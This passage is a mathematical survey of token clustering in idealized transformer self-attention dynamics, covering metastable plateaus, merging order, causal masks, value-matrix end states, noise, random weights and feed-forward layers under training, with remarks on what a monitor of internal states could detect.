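Random tokens in very high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so each token forms its own group, and at large β the whole configuration stays frozen for an exponentially long time. A long plateau therefore does not necessarily mean that the tokens have clustered together.

### The staircase of energy levels

The energy gives a second explanation of the slow motion. Tokens move along the gradient of the energy, which is exponentially small in β when the clusters are tight and far apart, so they hardly move. Geshkovski and colleagues use a general result by Otto and Reznikoff from 2007. If the gradient is at most δ on some set of configurations, and the energy rises steeply enough toward that set from nearby, then the system reaches the set in a time of order log(1/δ) and stays close to it for a time of order 1/δ. Geshkovski and colleagues checked these conditions for tokens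 on the circle, with δ = e^(−λβ/2), and expect the idea to extend to higher dimensions.

As two clusters approach each other, the gradient grows and they move faster. The energy therefore stays nearly constant for a long time, jumps when two clusters merge, and then stays nearly constant at a higher level.

If the clusters are tight and well separated, the energy level as a fraction of its maximum is close to the sum of the squares of the clusters' shares of the tokens. Four equal clusters give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. After one merger the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the level rises to 0.375. The next merger raises it to 0.5 if the two small clusters join, or to 0.625 if one of them joins the large cluster. The last merger raises it to 1.

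Geshkovski and colleagues proved that the staircase occurs, but only for a modified system. In that system, the tokens lie on a circle with gaps that grow quickly from one token to the next, β tends to infinity, and a rule fuses any two tokens that come close enough. Without this rule, they could not show that the remaining groups stay well separated after the first merger. It is still not known whether the original equation produces a staircase in general.

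### Three phases

Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, place the slow mergers at the end of a longer sequence. They let the number of tokens go to infinity and β grow slowly with it, and find three phases:

| Phase | Length in depth time | What the tokens do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Order 1 | Collapse onto a subspace set by Q, K and V |
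| Heat | Order β | Concentrate into clusters, or spread out |
| Pairing | Exponential in β | Merge, closest pair of clusters first |

In the alignment phase, each token moves almost independently of the others. The matrix VKᵀQ determines each token's path, and the tokens approach the eigenspace of its leading eigenvalue. This phase is the best supported, because the proof covers any invertible Q, K and V, provided the starting density is smooth and strictly positive. If all three matrices are the identity, nothing happens in this phase.

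The heat phase requires QᵀK and V to be multiples of the identity on that subspace. If V is positive, the token density follows the heat equation backward in time, so peaks sharpen. On a circle, the limiting equation shrinks a bell-shaped group of tokens with standard deviation s to a point in βs²/2 units of time, which is 12.5 units for s = 0.5 radians and β = 100. If V is negative, the heat equation runs forward and the tokens spread out.

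The heat phase requires each token to attend only to nearby tokens. In a uniform cloud, the average inner product between a token and the tokens it attends to is about 1 − (d−1)/(2β), so in 4,096 dimensions β would have to be far above 2,000 for this average to be close to 1. β could be much smaller if alignment had first confined the tokens to a low-dimensional subspace, because d would then be the dimension of that subspace.

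The results for the phases do not yet form one continuous proof. The analysis of each of the later two phases assumes an outcome of the phase before it, and Bruno and colleagues say the overall picture is not fully rigorous.

### Which clusters merge first

For the pairing phase, Bruno and colleagues treat each cluster as one particle and assume that one pair is closer than all others. They prove that, as β tends to infinity, this pair moves together along the shortest arc while every other cluster stays still. The result holds until just before the merger. It uses a clock slowed by the factor

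$$e^{\beta(1-\rho)},$$

where ρ is the cosine between the two clusters. At β = 10 the factor is 148 for a cosine of 0.5 and 2,981 for a cosine of 0.2.

These factors are not merging times. Rigollet's version of the theorem uses the initial cosine, but the proof by Bruno and colleagues uses the current one, so the factor shrinks as the clusters approach. Two equal clusters alone on the sphere follow the equiangular equation with n = 2:

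$$\dot{\rho} = \frac{2(1-\rho^2)}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\rho)}}.$$

Integrating this at β = 10 shows that a pair starting at a cosine of 0.5 reaches 0.9 after about 12 units, and a pair starting at 0.2 does so after about 168. The second pair spends most of that time near where it started:

| Cosine | Depth time elapsed | Energy, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 50.0% |
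| 0.5 | 156 | 50.3% |
| 0.7 | 165 | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 168 | 68.4% |

The cosines between clusters thus predict the order of merging, but at finite β the cluster sizes also matter. A token in a small cluster gives relatively more weight to a large neighbour, because its own cluster contributes less to the softmax. If one cluster has nine times as many tokens as the other, the pair initially closes about 4.6 times as fast as an equal pair at the same cosine. At β = 10, such an unequal pair at a cosine of 0.35 closes about as fast as an equal pair at 0.5. The rule that the closest pair merges first is reliable only when the difference in cosines, multiplied by β, outweighs the effect of cluster size.

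The theorem gives no guarantee at β = 10. Its proof relies on an error term that shrinks like e^(−β(1−cos(a/4))), where a is the difference in angle between the closest pair and the next closest. If those pairs have cosines of 0.5 and 0.2, the exponential is 0.97 at β = 10 and doesn't fall to 0.01 until β is about 1,400. So the forecast above relies on integrating the equation for isolated pairs.

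### How many clusters form

*Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) estimates how many clusters form under the unnormalized dynamics when tokens start uniformly at random on a circle. A perfectly uniform density would never change, but a random sample of n tokens has small irregularities, of relative size 1/√n. These can be written as a sum of waves, where the kth wave has k peaks around the circle. Each wave at first grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to k²I_k(β), where I_k is a modified Bessel function. The fastest-growing wave becomes the largest, and its number of peaks gives the estimated number of clusters.

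For large β, I_k(β) falls off roughly like e^(−k²/(2β)), so the fastest wave has about √(2β) peaks. The exact rates give 3 peaks at β = 5 and 4 at β = 7, and simulations with 10,000 tokens produced the same numbers of clusters. The initial irregularities are smaller when there are more tokens, so the time until clusters appear grows like log n, where n is the number of tokens. Simulations at β = 2 with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens confirmed this.

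The proof shows that the density develops a pattern that repeats k times around the circle, but it assumes that each repetition then shrinks to a single point. Without that assumption, there could be more than k clusters.

Rigollet reports a slightly larger estimate of the number of clusters, of order √(β log β), for tokens drawn from a Gaussian distribution on a line. The estimate comes from comparing self-attention with mean-shift clustering, an older algorithm that moves each data point toward the nearest peak of a smoothed density. Self-attention on the sphere moves tokens in the same way, with a smoothing width of about 1/√β, but recomputes the density as they move. The number of peaks in the initial smoothed density therefore gives an estimate of how many clusters will form. This estimate holds for β between roughly n^c and n^(2−c), where c is any small positive constant. In simulations,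 the count on the circle appears similar, up to logarithmic factors.

Neither estimate predicts how many clusters will form in a language model. In higher dimensions, Bruno and colleagues can identify the family of patterns that grows fastest, but this family doesn't determine the number of clusters. Real tokens also don't start out uniformly distributed, and the mean-shift view suggests that the number of clusters they form would depend mostly on how many peaks the text itself produces.

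### What a monitor could read

None of these papers tests a monitor, so what follows is an inference from their equations.

The energy would be a poor warning signal. In the table above, it rises by about a third of a percentage point over the first 156 of 168 units, and a monitor would have to detect that change against everything else that varies between layers. By the time the energy clearly rises, the merger is nearly over. Its level is more informative than its slope, because 1 divided by the level gives the effective number of equal clusters. From this an operator can tell how many mergers have already happened, but not when the next one is due.

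The cosine of the closest pair of clusters gives much earlier warning of a merger than the energy does. It shows which two clusters are likely to merge next, and it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the energy is almost flat. Ranking equal-sized pairs by how soon they are likely to merge doesn't require knowing β, but predicting the time of a merger does. Small errors in β change that prediction a lot. For a pair at a cosine of 0.2, raising β from 10 to 12 makes the merger take about four times as long. A monitor would also have to find the clusters first, account for their sizes, and update its forecast after each merger, since the new cluster is larger and lies in a different place.

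The total attention weight that tokens give to other groups is a third candidate. The model already calculates attention weights, and by the ε/w bound, a low total would show that the groups can't break up soon. The weakness is that a trained V can move a token in directions unrelated to its group.

In the idealized model, metastability also implies that steering a whole cluster of tokens should have a more lasting effect than steering one token equally hard. Suppose 32 tokens form one tight cluster at β = 10 and a steering vector turns one of them by 27 degrees. The other 31 pull it back to within one degree in about four units of depth time. If the same push turns the whole cluster, no nearby tokens pull it back, and the change lasts as long as the plateau does.

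### Whether real models are deep enough

Suppose that one layer counts as one unit of depth time. The equation for two equal clusters then shows which pairs could merge, meaning reach a cosine of 0.9, within 32 layers:

| β | Lowest starting cosine | Widest starting angle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.36 | 111° |
| 10 | 0.39 | 67° |
| 20 | 0.68 | 47° |

At β = 4 most pairs have time to merge, but at β = 20 only pairs that were already close do. A 32-layer model with a large effective β would therefore stop in the middle of a plateau, with several clusters left. For such a model, the theorems on metastable states are more relevant than the theorem on final collapse. Bruno and colleagues argued similarly in 2024 that real models are too shallow to reach a single cluster.

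Thirty-two layers may also be too few for clusters to form. The theorem's upper bound on the tightening time T₁ is always more than 2n, or 64 units for 32 tokens, so it can't guarantee tight clusters by the last layer. In the simulation with five tokens, clusters tightened in only about 9 units, but tokens that start uniformly distributed take longer to cluster as the context grows.

A real model also changes its weights at every layer, which could end a plateau early or create a new one. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) studies a toy version in which a token moves like a ball on a hill whose summit is also moving. Its analysis suggests that attention that changes across layers can produce metastable clusters too. A forecast based on one layer's cosines would then be valid only while later layers act roughly as that layer does.

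Even an accurate forecast would concern clusters merging as tokens pass through the layers. The closest-pair cosine at a fixed layer could serve as a warning of a repetition loop only if it drifted upward as the model generated more tokens, and the theorems don't predict that.

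## What changes with causal masks, general weights and noise

### A system that runs one way

A causal mask cuts off the sum in the self-attention dynamics at the token's own position:

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{i} p_{ij}\, V x_j\right), \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta \langle Qx_i, Kx_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i} e^{\beta \langle Qx_i, Kx_k\rangle}}$$

With a causal mask, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Each new token adds one path through the layers and leaves the earlier paths unchanged, so a longer answer doesn't bring earlier tokens closer to the infinite-depth limit that the theorems describe.

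This property holds in real GPT-type models, apart from rounding errors, because feed-forward networks and normalization act on each token separately. Generating new tokens therefore doesn't change the path of any existing token. This is true in good and bad answers alike, so it can't serve as a warning, but it affects how a monitor should be built. After 1,000 tokens, a new token takes part in only about 0.2% of the pairs that the interaction energy averages over. Even if the last 50 tokens all pointed the same way, the pairs among them would make up only 0.25% of the total. A monitor that averages over a recent window of tokens would react much faster.

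The mask also limits steering. A push at one position can change that token and later ones, but it can't repair anything earlier.

### Why every token ends at the first one

Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, proved that if V is the identity, then from almost every start

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} x_k(t) = x_1(0) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Token 1 is pulled only toward itself, and that pull has no tangent part, so it never moves. Only token 1 pulls on token 2, so token 2 moves toward token 1 unless it starts exactly opposite. Token 3 is pulled toward token 1 and toward token 2, which is itself approaching token 1. The same argument applies to each later token in turn. A token could also come to rest opposite token 1, but that position is unstable, and almost no starting points lead to it.

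The proof allows any Q, K and β and doesn't use the interaction energy. It only requires the attention weights to be positive and to vary smoothly with the tokens' positions. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe an extension to several heads and to weights that change with depth, as long as every head's value matrix is the identity, which isn't the case in trained models.

Convergence can also be very slow. With identity matrices, a causal mask halves the speed at which two tokens approach each other, because only one of them moves. At β = 10, a pair that starts at a cosine of 0.2 therefore needs about 336 units of depth time to reach 0.9, instead of 168. In longer contexts, the first token's direct pull is weak. If all tokens start at right angles to each other and β = 1, token 200 gives token 1 only 0.5% of its attention. Many trained models give the first token far more, making it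 an "attention sink".

Many models begin every input with the same marker. Under the causal mask, token 1 then follows the same path in every conversation, so we can't use its position to tell whether an answer is going wrong. It could still serve as a fixed reference point for measuring the positions of new tokens.

### What the mask does to the candidate invariants

With a causal mask, the energy is no longer an invariant, even with identity matrices. For example, if token 1 starts at 0° on a circle, token 2 at 60° and ten later tokens at 120°, with β = 1, token 2 moves toward token 1 and away from the later tokens. Most of the later tokens follow slowly because they attend mainly to one another. The energy initially falls by about 0.8% per unit of depth time.

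Tokens that start in a shared hemisphere still stay in it under a causal mask. The proof requires each token to move toward a weighted average of tokens in the hemisphere, and a mask only sets some of the weights to zero. This guarantee covers the tokens written so far, but a new token may start outside the hemisphere. The bound ε/w on how soon a token can leave its group also holds, again because the mask only sets some weights to zero.

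Long-lived clusters also appear with a causal mask, which makes it easier to see where they form. Karagodin and colleagues simulated 200 tokens on a circle at β = 64. By t = 150 the tokens had gathered into seven clusters, which hardly moved until at least t = 500. Some clusters form around tokens that start far from every earlier token. If all earlier tokens are at least 4/√β radians away, such a token gives each of them at most about 0.0004 times the weight it gives itself. Later tokens can't pull on it because of the mask, so it stays almost still while they gather around it.

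Karagodin and colleagues call such tokens strong Rényi centres, after a problem about cars that park at random along a street. They proved that these tokens stay nearly still for a long time. In d dimensions, the number of centres grows like β^((d−1)/2). Strong centres don't account for all the clusters in the simulation. A looser definition accounts for more of them, but it includes tokens that drift and merge.

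This suggests that, during generation, an operator could count how often a new token is far from all earlier ones at a chosen layer. The count would fall if the model began to repeat itself. Checking the text for repeated phrases would also detect this, so the count would be useful only if it fell before that check found the repetition.

### How the value matrix shapes the end state

An eigenvector of V is a direction that V stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. With a general value matrix, token 1 no longer stands still. Its path is

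$$x_1(t) = \frac{e^{tV}x_1(0)}{\lVert e^{tV}x_1(0)\rVert}.$$

If V stretches one direction by 8 and another by 3, the ratio of the first component to the second grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, per unit of depth time. Token 1 therefore turns toward the top eigenvector ξ or toward −ξ, depending on where it starts.

Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that the eigenvalues of V alone also decide where the other tokens go. Later work has confirmed part of this picture and refuted part of it:

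| Top eigenvalue | Independent directions that share it | Predicted end state | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | All | One cluster, at token 1's start | Proved |
| Positive | Two or more | One cluster, in their span | Proved in some cases |
| Positive | One | Clusters only at ξ and −ξ | False in general |
| Negative | Two or more | A cloud around their span | Seen in simulations |
| Negative | One | Two clouds, around ξ and −ξ | Seen in simulations |

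The clouds form because tokens repel one another when the top eigenvalue is negative. Some heads in the trained model ALBERT have a negative top eigenvalue.

*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* gives conditions that favour two opposite clusters, at ξ and −ξ. V must be symmetric and have the same eigenvectors at every depth. The matrix QᵀK must not mix ξ with other directions, and it may favour those directions over ξ only by less than 1/(2β). The earlier tokens must already have converged to ξ or −ξ. Apart from exceptional paths, the next token then comes arbitrarily close to ξ or −ξ again and again. The theorem doesn't show that the token stays there, so the result is weaker than the convergence to two clusters claimed in the abstract. According to the paper, trained models are also unlikely to meet the conditions exactly.

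### Attention can keep tokens apart

Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproves the two-cluster conjecture with an example small enough to check by hand. Let V stretch the horizontal direction by 8 and the vertical direction by 3, and let token 1 sit at its limit, (1, 0). Choose the attention scores so that βQᵀK is a diagonal matrix with entries 0 and k = 1.925. Token 2 then gives token 1 a score of zero and gives itself a score of k times its squared vertical coordinate. At x₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) its own score is 0.693, which is log 2, so it gives itself two thirds of its attention and token 1 one third. The attention output is

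$$\tfrac13 (8, 0) + \tfrac23 (-6.4,\ 1.8) = (-1.6,\ 1.2) = 2x_2.$$

The output points along the token, so it has no tangent part and token 2 stays where it is, 143° from token 1.

The position is also stable. If token 2 drifts toward (−1, 0), its vertical coordinate shrinks, it attends less to itself, and token 1 pulls it back. If it drifts the other way, it attends more to itself, and V pushes it back toward (−1, 0). In Yi's simulation, 38% of 20,000 random starts ended at a position of this kind. The position stays attracting in discrete layers of any step size, so its stability doesn't depend on approximating the layers with a differential equation.

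For this form of the scores, a stable position away from ξ and −ξ exists exactly when

$$k > \tfrac12 \quad \text{and} \quad r\, e^{k-1/2} > \sqrt{2k}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda-\mu}{\lambda},$$

where λ and μ are the larger and smaller eigenvalues of V. With eigenvalues 8 and 3, k has to exceed about 1.53. If the two eigenvalues differ by only 1%, k has to exceed about 6.4.

Yi also constructs a stable state with three clusters, each at least 90° from the others. In 20,000 simulated runs with those weights, 20% ended in three separate directions and the rest in one cluster. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that all results to date suggested collapse, but Yi's examples, which appeared in November, show that tokens in a masked model can stay apart forever.

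Steering would benefit from several stable positions, because a push could then have a lasting effect. If every token must end in one place, the effect of any push to a later token eventually disappears. In Yi's two-token example, a push that turns token 2 toward token 1 by less than about 38° fades, while a larger one moves it to token 1 permanently. A push at right angles to the token must be about 0.77 times the token's length to turn it by 38°.

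Yi proves, however, that if two or more directions share the top eigenvalue, every resting arrangement except a single cluster is unstable, because a trapped token can escape along the shared directions. All tokens merge from almost every starting arrangement if there are no more tokens than shared directions, or if only one direction lies outside them. Trained weights are unlikely to have exact ties between positive eigenvalues.

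### Checking the value matrix of a real model

General weights break the hemisphere argument, but a similar invariant takes its place. Suppose that a vector h satisfies hᵀV = λhᵀ with λ > 0, which makes it a left eigenvector of V. For a layer with step size 1, the update before normalization gives

$$\Big\langle h,\; x_i + \sum_j p_{ij} V x_j \Big\rangle = \langle h, x_i\rangle + \lambda \sum_j p_{ij} \langle h, x_j\rangle.$$

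If every token starts with a positive component along h, every term on the right is positive, so every component stays positive. This holds for any attention scores and any mask. Yi uses this property for directions that share the top eigenvalue, but the calculation works for any positive eigenvalue.

An operator with access to the weights could compute h for one head and check the signs while the model runs. The guarantee would extend to the whole attention stack only if all heads in all layers had the same h with a positive eigenvalue, and there is no reason to expect this in trained models. Feed-forward networks could also break the guarantee.

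The theorems on end states are harder to apply. As Yi points out, the rank of a single head's value map is at most the head's dimension. In Llama 3.1 8B that dimension is 128, while tokens have 4,096 coordinates, so at least 3,968 eigenvalues are zero. The two-cluster conjecture and Yi's counterexamples assume distinct positive eigenvalues, so neither covers such a head. A layer also adds up the outputs of many heads, each with its own attention weights, so no single value matrix governs the tokens after the first. Token 1 is an exception because its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, so the sum of the heads' value maps determines its attention update exactly.

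Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report experiments that avoid these assumptions. They ran GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B in a loop, feeding the final vectors back into the first layer. Across 100 prompts of 200 random tokens, the average cosine similarity to the first token approached 1, with and without feed-forward layers. In one example, GPT-2 XL's output still contained varied words after one pass, but after four passes every position decoded to "The". Trained weights can therefore produce collapse, but four passes amount to 192 layers, and GPT-2 XL normally uses 48.

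### Positional encoding

The idealized model does not represent word order. Real models encode it in several ways, and *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them in a system without masks or normalization.

Absolute encoding adds a position vector pᵢ to token i. The sum xᵢ + pᵢ follows the original equation, so this encoding shifts the paths but doesn't change the equation of motion. The usual design adds pᵢ only once, before the first layer, which changes only the starting positions.

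Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so that attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are in the text. Pham and colleagues argue that this encoding makes tokens more likely to spread out. They support this with simulations and with a trained model from which they removed normalization and feed-forward layers. In that model, distances between token vectors grew faster with rotary encoding, but so did the vectors' lengths. Longer vectors can lie farther apart without pointing in more different directions, so the result provides little evidence about clustering on the sphere.

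When the value matrix is the identity, rotary encoding does not change the end state. The theorem that every token converges to the first one holds for any positive, smooth attention weights, including rotary weights.

Pham and colleagues also found a new one-way quantity for full attention. Let W be the matrix that gives the attention scores, and let A = W(Vᵀ)⁻¹, where V follows their convention of multiplying tokens from the right. If A is symmetric, then

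$$(x_i - x_j)^\top A\, (x_i - x_j)$$

never decreases for any pair of tokens. The reason is that A times each token's velocity is the gradient of one convex function, log Σⱼ exp(uᵀWxⱼ), evaluated at u = xᵢ. Gradients of a convex function at two points always differ in a direction that makes the quantity grow.

This covers many weights that the energy argument excludes, and an operator could test directly whether A is symmetric. But the proof requires all tokens to share the same convex function. A causal mask gives each token its own sum, and rotary encoding gives each position its own scores, so the proof does not apply to most current language models. The proof also requires V to be invertible, and the value map of a single head is not.

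### Independent noise

Some models add an independent random push to each token. On a circle at β = 0, the self-attention dynamics reduce to the Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators, which Polyanskiy and colleagues generalize. With noise of strength D, each token's angle φᵢ obeys

$$d\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \sin(\varphi_j - \varphi_i)\, dt + \sqrt{2D}\, dB_i,$$

where the Bᵢ are independent Brownian motions. Attraction amplifies small clumps in a uniform cloud of tokens, and noise smooths them out. In the limit of many tokens, a clump with one peak grows at rate ½ − D. The tokens therefore stay spread out if D is above ½, or equivalently if the attraction is less than twice the noise strength.

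The same calculation for softmax attention at positive β gives a growth rate for a pattern with k peaks of

$$k^2\left(\frac{I_k(\beta)}{\beta\, I_0(\beta)} - D\right),$$

with the same Bessel functions Iₖ as in the estimate of how many clusters form. The one-peak pattern has the highest threshold. It is about 0.45 at β = 1, 0.22 at β = 4 and 0.09 at β = 10, so sharper attention needs less noise to keep tokens spread out. The calculation covers only small irregularities, and clusters that already exist might survive stronger noise. *Phase transitions for the noisy transformer model in arbitrary dimension* (2026) studies such transitions beyond the circle.

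With independent noise, the energy no longer has to rise, because random pushes can separate merged tokens. For the unnormalized dynamics in the mean-field limit, the energy plus D times the entropy of the token distribution can still only rise. However, it is hardly feasible to estimate that entropy from a few thousand tokens in thousands of dimensions.

The layers of a deployed model contain no such noise. The randomness in generation comes from choosing the next word, after the last layer. Nobody can compute D from a model's weights, and the threshold has no direct counterpart in a running model.

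### Random weights

Before training, a model's weights are random, and each layer's random matrices act on all tokens at once. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* analyses this shared randomness in a model without a mask. Each layer draws a new value matrix with mean zero, while Q and K stay fixed. For two tokens with QᵀK equal to the identity, only two outcomes are possible: the tokens merge or they end up exactly opposite each other. Merging always has a positive probability. Opposite ends are possible exactly when

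$$\cosh(2\beta) > d - 2.$$

| Dimension d | β above which tokens can end up opposite |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.38 |
| 128 | 2.76 |
| 4,096 | 4.51 |

Without randomness, almost every pair merges for any β. If two tokens are opposite, their attention averages are opposite too, and any value matrix maps these to opposite outputs because it acts linearly, so the tokens can stay opposite. Simulations with 40,000 runs per setting, in 4 to 10 dimensions, closely matched the predicted boundary. With three or more tokens, opposite pairs also appeared and lasted, but there is no proof for that case.

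A second model in the paper is closer to a trained network. It combines the steady pull of an identity value matrix with a random multiple of that pull, with strength ε. Under the unnormalized dynamics, two tokens merge with probability 1 if ε² < 2e^(−β) and end up opposite each other with probability 1 if ε² > 2e^(−β). At β = 10, the critical ε is only about 0.01.

The threshold follows from how a layer changes a small gap between two tokens. A layer with step ω divides the gap by 1 + ωe^β. When ω varies at random, the layers that widen the gap have more effect than those that narrow it. For example, dividing by 1.5 and then by 0.5 leaves the gap a third larger. Above the critical ε, this effect outweighs the steady pull that narrows the gap.

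Shared noise can itself drive tokens together instead of separating them. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) studies a related system where this happens and gives estimates for any number of tokens.

Random weights also weaken the case for forecasting mergers from the closest pair of clusters. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* reports no sign of long-lived intermediate clusters in its simulations, and at large β the tokens reached their end state much faster than without randomness. An operator could check, layer by layer, whether a trained model's value matrices still resemble independent random draws. Even if they did, the probabilities in these theorems describe the draw of the weights, which stay fixed after training, so they don't give the chance that a particular answer will fail.

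## What changes with feed-forward layers and training

In the results so far, only attention moves the tokens, and its weights are fixed in advance or random. In a real layer each token also passes through a feed-forward network, and training chooses the weights of both parts. The feed-forward network adds a second term to the self-attention dynamics:

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j p_{ij}\, V x_j + u_t(x_i)\Big)$$

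The new term u_t depends on depth t and token i's position, but not on the other tokens, so it acts as an external field on the sphere.

### When the field overrides attention

A strong enough field can send the tokens anywhere. Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026), in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, start from the fact that attention outputs an average of the vectors Vxⱼ. Its length therefore never exceeds ‖V‖, the most by which V stretches any unit vector. Suppose the field pushes every token toward a chosen point x₀ with strength k. Their calculation then implies that the angle θ between a token and x₀ changes at a rate of

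$$\dot\theta \leq -(k - \lVert V\rVert).$$

If k exceeds ‖V‖ by 0.1, a token that starts 90° away from x₀ reaches a small region around x₀ within about 16 units of depth time. Every token eventually enters this region and stays there, unless it started exactly opposite x₀. This holds for any Q and K, and also with a causal mask, because the argument requires only that the attention weights are positive and add up to 1.

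A weaker field can fail to gather the tokens at x₀. For example, if V rotates every vector by 90°, attention pushes all tokens gathered at x₀ sideways with strength 1, and no field weaker than that can cancel the push. In simulations of this case with 100 tokens in 10 dimensions, the tokens began to gather at x₀ as k reached 1, as predicted.

Feed-forward layers don't necessarily prevent clustering. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) studies fixed weights in which each neuron's output direction is parallel to its input direction. The feed-forward layer's field is then the gradient of a potential. Under the unnormalized dynamics with attracting tokens, the interaction energy plus this potential never decreases. This sum is still largest when all tokens form a single cluster, and the feed-forward weights determine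 only where that cluster is.

When attention makes tokens repel one another, they spread evenly if there is no feed-forward layer. Adding a feed-forward layer generically makes their resting states consist of separate points. On a circle at large β, no group of these points within a distance of 1/(2√β) can hold more than about 57% of the tokens.

### Training as a control problem

Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, ask which field training would choose. They use the unnormalized dynamics in the mean-field limit, with independent noise of strength ε on each token. QᵀK and V both equal one symmetric matrix A, which stays the same at every depth and absorbs β. The feed-forward network has the form

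$$u_t(x) = W_t\,\sigma(x),$$

where σ computes a fixed set of features. Training changes only W_t, separately at each depth.

Their energy has the opposite sign from the interaction energy and includes a term for the noise:

$$E(\mu) = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Ent}(\mu) - \frac12 \iint e^{\langle x, Ay\rangle}\, d\mu(x)\, d\mu(y)$$

Ent(μ) is larger when the tokens are more concentrated. Without a feed-forward layer, the energy E can only fall, and at low noise it falls mainly because tokens gather. Feed-forward layers can raise it again. The energy gap Δ is the difference between E and its lowest possible value, so a small gap means that the tokens are tightly clustered.

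Training minimizes

$$J(W) = \ell(\mu_T) + \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}}{2}\int_0^T \lVert W_t\rVert^2\, dt.$$

The first term is the loss, which depends only on the tokens' arrangement at the final depth T. The second is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This is an optimal-control problem in which W_t is the control that steers the tokens and weight decay penalizes large controls.

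### Two wells

If A were the identity, a cluster would have the same energy in every direction. Isobe and colleagues assume instead that A has positive eigenvalues and that the largest, λ₁, exceeds the second, λ₂. At low noise the energy then has exactly two lowest points, or wells. One is a tight cluster around the top eigenvector e₁, and the other is its mirror image around −e₁. As the noise vanishes, every other stationary arrangement has an energy gap of at least

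$$\Delta_0 = \tfrac12 \min\{\sinh\lambda_1,\; e^{\lambda_1} - e^{\lambda_2}\}.$$

The first option is the energy difference from splitting the tokens equally between e₁ and −e₁. The second is the energy difference from moving the whole cluster to the second eigenvector. With λ₁ = 1, Δ₀ is 0.40 if λ₂ = 0.65 and only 0.13 if λ₂ = 0.9.

### Why training acts on the last layers

Suppose a feed-forward layer turns the whole cluster slightly away from e₁. For a tight cluster without noise, attention shrinks this angle at a rate of

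$$e^{\lambda_1}(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2).$$

With λ₁ = 1, less than 1% of a push made five units before the output remains when λ₂ = 0.65, and about 26% remains when λ₂ = 0.9. A push just before the output keeps its full effect in both cases.

Gradient descent therefore changes the last layers most. Isobe and colleagues start with the tokens in a well and with W = 0, and take one gradient step with a small learning rate α. The update at depth t depends on how much the final loss would change if a token moved at that depth. This sensitivity fades exponentially with distance from the output. Near the last layer, the energy gap then satisfies

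$$\Delta(\mu_t) \geq \tfrac14\Big(\alpha\,\Omega_t\, G\, e^{-R(T-t)} - \alpha^2 C\Big)_+^2,$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. G measures how much the loss varies with a token's position, R sets how quickly the effect grows toward the output, and Ω_t reflects how well the available features can produce the required push. If G is zero, the loss gives no reason to leave the cluster, and the theorem guarantees no escape.

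### The turnpike bound

The main theorem describes fully optimized weights instead of a single step. For every sufficiently deep network, the energy gap satisfies

$$\Delta(\mu_t) \leq C\big(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\big),$$

where C and a don't depend on the depth T. The first term shrinks with distance from the input, and the second grows toward the output. If a = 0.25, the bound halfway through is 3.7% of C for a depth of 32 and 0.009% for a depth of 80. Control theorists call this a turnpike bound, because a long journey is cheapest if most of it follows the motorway, even when neither end is on it.

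In the early layers, attention gathers the tokens into a cluster without help from the feed-forward weights, so the optimal feed-forward layers do little. In the middle layers, pushing tokens out of the cluster would require larger weights, and attention would undo most of the push before the output. Near the end, too few layers remain for attention to undo it, so the feed-forward layers can move the tokens to reduce the loss. The proof shows that the optimal W_t is exponentially small except near the last layers.

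The theorem allows a final escape but doesn't prove one happens, because it gives only an upper bound on the energy gap. The lower bound applies only to one gradient step from a clustered start. The theorem also requires the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss to be less than λ_regΔ₀/(8C_σ), where C_σ is the largest squared length of the feature vector. Under that condition, the optimal feed-forward weights can't raise the energy gap by more than Δ₀/4, so any escape the theorem covers is small.

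The guaranteed rate a is also smaller when attention is sharp (large λ₁), because it contains a factor of order λ₁e^(−λ₁), which is 0.37 at λ₁ = 1 and 0.00045 at λ₁ = 10. For large λ₁, the theorem may therefore guarantee a plateau only in networks far deeper than real ones.

### The simulations

Isobe and colleagues simulated 64 tokens on a circle over 80 units of depth time, with λ₁ = 1. The weights could change every 0.25 units, which gave 320 separately trained settings. The tokens started in a loose group around e₁.

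Without training, the tokens gathered and stayed together. When the model was trained to point the tokens toward the second eigenvector, they gathered, stayed near e₁ for most of the depth, and then turned together by about 89° near the end. When it was trained to make the words predicted from the final tokens match a target mix, the tokens spread out near the end instead.

Smaller values of λ₂ gave a flatter plateau and a sharper final turn. This fits the restoring rate above, since attention undoes early pushes faster when λ₂ is smaller.

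Each robustness setting had 20 runs:

| Setting | Runs with clustering, plateau and escape |
|---|---|
| Reference | 20 of 20 |
| Noise ε from 0 to 0.01 (four values) | 79 of 80 |
| Noise ε = 0.1 | 0 of 20 |
| Depth 40, 80 or 120 | 60 of 60 |
| 32, 64 or 128 tokens | 60 of 60 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 20 of 20 |
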